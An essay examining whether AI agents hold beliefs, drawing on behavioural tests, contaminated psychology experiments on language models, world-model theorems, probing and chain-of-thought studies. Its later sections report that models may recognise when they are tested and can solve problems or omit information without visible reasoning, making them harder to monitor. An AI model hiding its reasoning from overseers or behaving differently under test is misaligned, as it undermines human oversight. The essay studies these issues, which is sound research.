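Rats don't know what psychologists find convincing. No one has shaped octopuses and crabs to behave like people either, so Andrews and Birch conclude that when these animals show many signs of feeling, the best explanation is that they feel. The usual difficulty with unfamiliar animals is instead that people fail to notice the signs.

There are exceptions. The horse Clever Hans picked up on what his audience expected, and people had trained him to give answers that impressed them. Natural selection can also produce sensible behaviour without beliefs, as Heyes and Dickinson warned. But in these cases the rival explanation leads to different predictions. If Hans was relying on his audience, he should fail when nobody present knows the answer. An animal acting out of habit should keep working for food after the food has become worthless to it.

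The rival hypothesis that an agent only acts as a believer would is much harder to test, because it predicts the same behaviour as the hypothesis that the agent has beliefs. But it creates a difficulty for the gaming objection, because anyone who relies on it has to explain how the agent manages to act like a believer in every new situation.

The gaming problem depends on how a machine was trained. Birch thinks it would not arise for a computer copy of an animal's brain, made neuron by neuron, because nobody would have trained the copy on human behaviour.

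### Copying someone who keeps track of the facts

Suppose a coding agent is looking for a function in a project of 20 files. Each file may or may not have been searched already, so there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible situations. To imitate a careful programmer well, the agent has to respond differently in nearly all of them, and no set of recordings covers more than a few.

In principle, a machine could store a response for every situation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that conversed by looking up a stored reply to anything anyone might say. Palminteri and Wu answer that no physical machine could do this, because it would need impossibly large storage and take far too long to find each reply. An imitator therefore has to work out what to do from something smaller, such as which files it has ruled out, and to that extent it has to keep track of the facts to imitate someone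 who does.

A record of which files are done isn't yet a belief about where the function is. An agent also needs that record to follow the rule "open the next file on the list", and it could follow the rule without any view about where the function is. This explanation would fail only if the imitation extended further, for example to going straight to a file when an error message mentions it, and avoiding that file when the task is to leave the function alone.

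An imitator might also keep track of what someone else would believe. An actor playing a mistaken detective has to remember whom the detective suspects, without suspecting that person. This comparison fits a chatbot playing a character well, but it fits an agent repairing a real program less well. The agent has the same evidence as the programmer it imagines, and only the real files determine whether the repair succeeds. If the agent works out what a sensible person would conclude from that evidence and then relies on the conclusion, it is doing most of what a believer does.

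The two come apart where people predictably go wrong. An agent that only copied people should make their mistakes as well.

### Arguments from training history

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines attempts to explain away apparent signs of mind in chatbots by pointing to how developers trained them. Some people argue that a mental explanation is unnecessary because training already explains the behaviour, while others argue that the training rules a mental explanation out.

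An explanation from training makes a mental explanation unnecessary only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation from training is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete in the case of reasoning and similar abilities. Training on prediction may itself have taught a model to reason, since the model has to complete passages such as "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…". They make an exception for reports of feelings. Training on people's descriptions of their feelings plausibly explains such reports completely, and competes with the explanation that the model feels something.

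They also question whether training explains the behaviour better than beliefs do. The training explanation is simpler because it adds no mental states, but "it was trained to predict text" fits any output and so predicts none in particular. If a model passes a test about what other people believe, the explanation that it understands beliefs at least predicts that it will pass other tests of the same ability.

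This is a good reply to anyone who treats a description of training as proof that models lack beliefs. It doesn't fully answer the gaming problem, which arises even if the two explanations are compatible. A student who has seen the exam answers may also know the subject, but their mark is no longer evidence that they do. The reply does show that a sceptic needs a more specific rival explanation. One candidate is that the model matches superficial patterns. If so, Grzankowski and colleagues note, it should fail when the details of a test change.

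Arguments that training rules out a mental state depend on a claim about what that state requires. Emily Bender and colleagues held that language models can't understand text because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Someone could similarly argue that a belief about files requires a history of dealing with files. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that nobody has established such requirements, and that models may have learned to represent people's thoughts anyway. An agent trained with rewards on real programs would also have some of the history that a model trained only on text lacks.

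### Whether a perfect imitation would believe

The robotic patient can show every sign of pain without feeling any, but it is less clear that anything could do everything a belief does without being a belief. In the case of addition, a machine that imitated an accountant perfectly, for all numbers, would actually be adding.

Grzankowski and colleagues draw a related distinction between demanding mental states, such as conscious experience, and undemanding ones, which on some accounts include belief and desire. They use the term "F-belief" for a state with the content and causal role that Fodor required of beliefs. They argue that an F-belief would be a real mental state even if human belief involves more, such as self-awareness or emotion.

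If that is right, the gaming problem is less serious for belief than for feeling, because a system that perfectly imitated what a belief does would have the belief. This follows easily from interpretationism, but representationalists would add that the inner causes of the behaviour have to match too.

No agent imitates people perfectly, though. Researchers observe only some of an agent's actions and infer the rest, and the agent may have learned to imitate only what they observe, just as the oil companies met only the published criteria. For belief, the practical worry is that the training text includes the tests themselves.

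### Tests that the model already knows

In an experiment by Solomon Asch, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When several actors first gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about a third of the time. In experiments released in August 2026, researchers ran this and other classic studies on language models. They varied whether the instructions named the psychological effect, and whether the task used the textbook material or invented material with the same structure.

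OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in the textbook version of the experiment when the instructions did not name the experiment. When they did, it followed the group 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct line. When invented symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment raised the rate from zero to 39%. A researcher who ran only the named version would have found a strong tendency to conform, which the model did not show when the experiment was not named.

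Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed on 46% of trials when the instructions named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative. With the invented symbols, this fell to 4%. We would expect this drop if the model had mostly been reproducing a result from its training data.

People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it, according to the figure the researchers used for comparison. Gpt-oss-120B showed almost no such effect under any condition. This counts against the idea that the model simply copies what people do, although the instructions said that stopping would be cheaper, and its training text surely includes advice against continuing a project because of money already spent.

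New material can also change what a test measures. People's estimates drift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. When tested for this effect, gpt-oss-120B ignored the number if asked about a real quantity, but gave an answer close to it if the quantity was invented. The researchers point out that relying on the number may be sensible in the second case, since it was the only information the model had.

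Some experiments did not transfer at all. In a study of whether people return favours, a model described in one sentence as agreeable always complied with a request, and one described as disagreeable almost never did, whether or not they had received a favour. Another study asked models how many others shared their preferences, but the "others" were further samples of the same model, which are far more alike than people are. Tests of belief face the same difficulty, because a hundred runs of one agent are more like a hundred trials with one rat than like trials with a hundred rats. In a third study, the model often refused to divide points between groups, and the researchers' software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.

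Smith and colleagues' work on the MASK scenarios suggests that models can sometimes tell they are being tested even when nobody says so. As of August 2026, the researchers had not yet tried giving a task a false name, such as calling the Asch task a study of estimates. That would help show whether a model recognises an experiment or just follows the label.

Familiar material can also make models look worse. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models have given this answer even to a version in which the mother dies. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah. A mistake on a well-known puzzle therefore doesn't show that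 a model can't keep track of the facts elsewhere.

They add that changing the names in a story isn't enough to make a test new, but nobody knows how much change is enough. People also do better on familiar kinds of problem, so it would be unfair to require models to succeed without using anything they have learned.

### A test with no human precedent

One way to avoid the gaming problem would be to keep the relevant text out of training, as Susan Schneider proposed for the test of machine consciousness she designed with Edwin Turner. Birch objects that nobody could thoroughly check so much text, and that a language model trained on a collection small enough to check would lose its abilities. The plan would not work for belief, because nearly everything people write describes someone acting on a belief. Birch concludes that researchers should look for signs inside the system. According to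 *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to his later work, the problem may still be solvable in a way that keeps behaviour useful as evidence.

For belief, a behavioural test can go some way if the correct action is new even though the topic is not. Such a test should have these features:

- Chance settles the facts that matter, separately for each run, so no text can contain the answer.
- The agent learns how its surroundings work from results, without instructions that state the rule or name the test.
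- Habit, copying and other definite rivals predict different actions from belief.
- The same information has to guide opposite actions when the goal changes.

Suppose seven slots, numbered 0 to 6 in a ring, each hold a record. Opening a slot shows the agent the record in it, then moves all the records round the ring. In one run, opening an even-numbered slot moves them forward two places, and opening an odd-numbered slot moves them back three. Each run uses randomly chosen distances, which the agent has to discover in a practice period.

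The agent then opens slot 3 and sees a blue record, which moves back to slot 0. It opens slot 4 for another job, which moves the blue record forward to slot 2. Next, a message falsely reports that another program has just opened slot 5. The blue record is still in slot 2, but if the message were true, the record would have moved back three places, past slot 0 to slot 6.

The experimenter now continues the session in two copies. In one, the agent has to fetch the blue record and may open any slot. In the other, the agent has to open slot 2 or slot 6, and learns that opening the blue record will destroy that record.

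| What guides the agent | Slot opened to fetch the record | Slot opened to spare the record |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief that the record is in slot 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Where it last saw the record | 3 | No preference |
| The slot mentioned most recently | 5 | No preference |

An agent with the false belief would destroy the record while trying to spare it. An agent choosing at random would make both errors in one run out of 14, and would make both in all of five runs only about once in 540,000. The experimenter could then reveal that the message was false and rerun both choices. The first copy should now open slot 2 and the second slot 6.

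People don't use filing systems that work like this, and their habit of looking where they last saw something would fail. The agent would still be using arithmetic and puzzle-solving that it learned from human text. A sceptic could say that the agent calculated where the record was and acted on the answer for two opposite purposes without believing it. But that objection no longer depends on how the agent was trained, because it would apply equally to a person who worked out the record's position on paper.

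The test would not stay new for long. Andrews and Birch remarked that their own essay would soon be in language models' training data, and a published description of the moving records would end up there too.

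## Whether an internal picture of the surroundings governs the action

In the test with the moving records, an agent that opens slot 6 to fetch the blue record and slot 2 to spare it seems to have a picture of where the records are and to act on it. A theorem shows that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must contain accurate information about how its surroundings work. To find out whether this information guides the agent's actions, researchers also have to locate it inside the agent and change it.

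### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved their theorem under these assumptions:

- The surroundings have a limited number of possible states. The agent can always see the current state, and can get from any state to any other.
- Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability.
- The agent accepts any goal of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and any choice between such goals.
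- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

They assume nothing about how developers built or trained the agent. From its choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most:

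√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.02. Even an agent that succeeds at goals of that length only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have the probability right to within about 0.06.

The observer recovers these probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a kitchen drawer sometimes sticks. The observer tells a robot to press either a red or a green button, then pull the drawer ten times, closing it after each pull. The robot succeeds if it pressed red and the drawer opens at most six times, or if it pressed green and the drawer opens more than six times. The robot can't change how often the drawer opens, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely result.

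If a pull opens the drawer 70% of the time, the chance of more than six openings in ten pulls is about 65%, so the robot should press green. The chance of more than seven is only about 38%, so the robot should switch to red if the observer raises the limit from six to seven. From that switch, the observer can infer that the probability of a pull opening the drawer is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to about 0.694 to 0.704.

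Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on a simple agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such information if its goals are so short that it must achieve each one with its next action. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely, and a habit could supply that.

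The original theorem doesn't cover language model agents, which choose their words partly at random and rarely see all of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The proof for randomising agents requires them to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. This makes sense because a robot that chose between red and green by tossing a coin would succeed half the time however often the drawer stuck, so its choices couldn't be used to work out how often the drawer sticks.

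It is still hard to show that a coding agent meets the theorem's conditions, because a real project has no fixed list of possible states and nobody can test an agent on every goal. But the theorem gives reason to expect that an agent with broad success on long tasks has learned much about the effects of its actions.

### Why a predictive model is not yet a belief

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices contain a model of its surroundings. They note that this doesn't show the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

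Suppose someone recorded which route a taxi driver takes to every address at every hour of the day. A stranger could work out from this list how fast traffic moves on each road. The driver probably has beliefs about traffic and the list does not, but the theorem applies equally to the driver and to a machine that looks up routes in the list.

Beliefs can also be false, but this method applies only to agents that succeed, so it recovers how the surroundings really work. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent instead does well by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version, though, assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which is what we want to find out.

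The recovered model is also limited to the results of each action. It could include the equivalent of a rat's belief that pressing a lever brings food, but not a belief about the current situation, such as that a function is in a certain file. An agent that can see everything around it may not need beliefs of that kind.

### A decoded belief and the move that follows

Okcu and colleagues looked inside an agent for a picture of the current state and measured how well the agent's moves fitted that picture. They used GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that Arghal and colleagues had tested, on one 9 by 9 board with a key and a locked door. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. For each decision, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it chose when it had to answer immediately.

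Probes estimated where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Okcu and colleagues combined these estimates into a probability for each possible state, and treated the result as the agent's belief. To estimate what the agent wanted, they looked for the state values that would best explain its moves, assuming that it tends to move to states it values more.

With both estimates, they could calculate how much value the agent lost, on average over the states it might be in, by not making the best move for each state. They call this the expected regret, Δ, and split it into two parts:

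Δ = R + I

R = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

I = expected value of choosing after learning the true state − expected value of the best move now

R is the belief-action gap, the value lost by taking an action instead of the best one given the decoded belief. I is the value of learning exactly which state the agent is in.

In the paper's made-up example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47 given its belief. Moving up would have an expected value of 3.95, so R is 1.48. If the agent could learn its exact position before moving, it could expect 5.34, so I is 1.39 and the total regret is 2.87. Only R measures a failure to act on the belief, because an agent that acted perfectly on an uncertain belief would still lose I.

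The table gives the averages. The regret figures cover all the decisions, and the position figures cover states the researchers had not used to train the probes.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Decoded position exactly right | 34.8% | 13.1% |
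| Decoded position at most one step off | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After the agent reasoned, its moves fitted the decoded belief better, although the decoded position had become much vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't improve the fit simply by giving the agent a sharper picture of the board.

That conclusion depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after. Picking one of the four directions at random would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in R may come from the values describing the agent better after reasoning, rather than from the agent acting more on its belief.

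The picture may also be less vague than it looks, because the probes read the activations at only three tokens, at the end of the prompt or of the reasoning. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have little need to represent its exact position at those tokens, and it can still attend to the board earlier in the text.

In a separate experiment on boards with four rooms, the researchers fitted values first to the agent's own moves and then to the best possible moves. The first set predicted the agent's moves 45% of the time, and the second predicted the best moves 96% of the time. The activations evidently contained enough information to work out a good move, but the fitting procedure did part of the calculation, so the model may not have worked out the move itself.

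Okcu and colleagues also describe three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a wall. When they asked the model separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. Its answer clearly conflicted with its action, but the question may have made the model check a cell that it hadn't checked when choosing its move. The three cases came from a small set chosen mostly for the agent's mistakes, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur.

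### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's moves. They first gave the model the board from one decision and part of its written reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. When they made it choose immediately, it gave the move that went with the reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that board 13% to 17%.

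A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning with a sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the move in the sentence. If the probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed its choice only about 10% of the time.

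Targeted edits to the activations mostly failed to produce the intended move. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with a certain move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

The activations must matter, because the text affects the next move only through the activations it produces. The researchers may have missed this effect because they edited the wrong layers or too few tokens. Their edits also targeted the choice of move rather than the internal picture of the board. A direct test would alter the activations so that the probes decode a different cell as the agent's position, then check whether the agent makes the right move for that cell.

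Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a simple board on which every move has a predictable result. They also caution that what their probes read from the activations may not be what the model believes, and that the values they inferred may not be what it wants. The model may still use the information that the failed edits targeted.

### Two answers competing inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues had more success in changing what a model favoured. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with a false hint, such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York." The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers tracked how strongly each model's activations represented "Paris" and "New York" as it reasoned.

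To do this, they copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the model, in place of the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They checked whether the model wrote about Paris or New York. They repeated this at many points and layers, and called the share of runs that produced each answer that answer's Belief Dominance. Subtracting the false answer's share from the true answer's gives a score between −1 and +1.

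For Gemma, the typical score was 0.45 without any hint. It was −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and −0.40 when it attributed the claim to a reliable source such as an encyclopedia. When the prompt mentioned the false answer only in an unrelated sentence, the score was 0.34, so the change was not just an effect of the word appearing in the prompt. Both models tended to give the answer with the higher dominance as their final answer.

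The researchers then strengthened the answer that the model had not chosen, by repeatedly adding activations that represented it. This succeeded in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the task. A case counted as a success if the model's relative preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction, even if its answer stayed the same. A shift in that direction would happen half the time by chance.

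This is good evidence that the represented answers affect the model's choice, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs, since someone can think about New York while being certain that it isn't the capital of France. Gemma's score was lowest, at −0.49, when the prompt told the model to treat the user's claims as authoritative. A model following that instruction could prepare to answer "New York" without taking it to be true. The only action tested was giving a final answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same representation would guide a search or a booking.

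Written reasoning also makes a model's beliefs harder to measure. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations recorded after a model has explained itself may contain information copied from the explanation. If the model has just written "the user claims it is New York", a method that finds New York in its activations may partly be detecting those words.

### Whether the written reasoning is the belief

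Changing an agent's written reasoning can change its actions, so the agent's beliefs might be stored in that reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested what such text contributes. The agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They were sometimes told that a file's lock status had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so they had to work that out from the history, which they could always see.

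Without written reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning, it did so in about 2%. Replacing the reasoning with an equally long row of dots gave no such benefit, so the improvement depended on the content of the reasoning and not just on the extra computation.

The researchers then made pairs of histories that were identical except that a file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. When Qwen3-8B reasoned from each history itself, it moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the researchers gave it the locked history with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, so its action followed the reasoning text almost regardless of the history.

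For some facts, the model may have had no correct belief until it wrote its reasoning. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether files were locked after an odd number of changes, which made the last stated value wrong. Without reasoning, the model would rank a locked file as more likely to be locked than an unlocked one only 28% of the time, worse than guessing. After reasoning, this rose to 77%. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 56% with or without reasoning, so writing doesn't always have this effect.

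Other results suggest that the reasoning text carries a decision more than a belief. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements in the reasoning about whether the file was locked, the model's move changed in just one pair. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 32% of attempts when given a correct table of every lock instead of its own reasoning, compared with 6% when given its own reasoning on the same histories.

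A belief that a file is locked should stop an agent from moving it, and make the agent unlock it if the task requires that. A plan to move the file couldn't have both effects. But the edited reasoning still contained its old conclusion, so the agent may just have followed the last thing it had written. A fairer test would change the statement about the lock, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. The researchers could then give the model the opposite task and see whether the same changed statement led to the opposite action.

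Old notes can also mislead a model. Qwen3-8B moved a locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its notes, which had correctly recorded the file as unlocked before it was locked, and didn't reason afresh. It did so in 10 when it couldn't see the notes. The notes worked like a belief that the model failed to update.

Even when written reasoning guides an action, the belief behind it may be in the model rather than in the text. Models seem to make some decisions before they write their reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on activations from just before a model began to reason. On most tasks, the probes predicted its final answer with a score above 0.9, where guessing scores 0.5. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found often changed the answer.

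Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for decisions about whether to call a tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the model's activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision, so in such cases it is a poor guide to why the model acted.

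But *Why2Speak* describes a model whose decision a probe could not reliably detect until the end of the reasoning. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, hardly better than the 0.63 that researchers could get from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.98, though by then it may have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written.

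The agents in Okcu and colleagues' grid world were in between. Before reasoning, they gave the move they eventually made a probability of about 35% on average. Their favoured move changed about six times per decision and typically settled halfway through the reasoning. Where the researchers could identify a sentence that committed to the move, the favoured move had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

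These results suggest that written reasoning may play different roles in different tasks. If a model already has a good idea of what to do, its reasoning may mostly record or defend a decision. If it has to combine many events, as with the file locks, it may need to write to reach a conclusion. In that case, a representationalist could count both the text and the activations that use it as part of the belief, but would need evidence that the same text can guide different actions when the goal changes.

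### When models reason without writing

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several changes that make agents harder to oversee. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

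A model that can solve a mathematics problem without written reasoning must carry its intermediate results in its activations. Written reasoning therefore can't be the only place where a model keeps information that guides its actions, and an agent that writes nothing before it acts may still be acting on a detailed picture of its surroundings. But solving a mathematics problem is different from keeping track of files, and a model that can manage without written reasoning may still rely on it when allowed to write.

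The finding also makes written reasoning weaker evidence of what an agent doesn't believe. If Qwen3-8B never mentions that a file's lock has changed, it has probably failed to take the change into account, because it seldom does so without writing out its reasoning. The same omission by a much stronger model would be little evidence of that. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, so a model may be using information that its written reasoning omits.

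Repeating the file-lock experiment with a stronger model would show how much this matters. The researchers could first check that the model handles the locks correctly without writing out any reasoning, and then give it the reasoning written for the other history. If it still left the locked file alone, its own picture of the files would have outweighed the text. If it moved the file, the text would have governed its action, even though the model could have worked out on its own that the file was locked.
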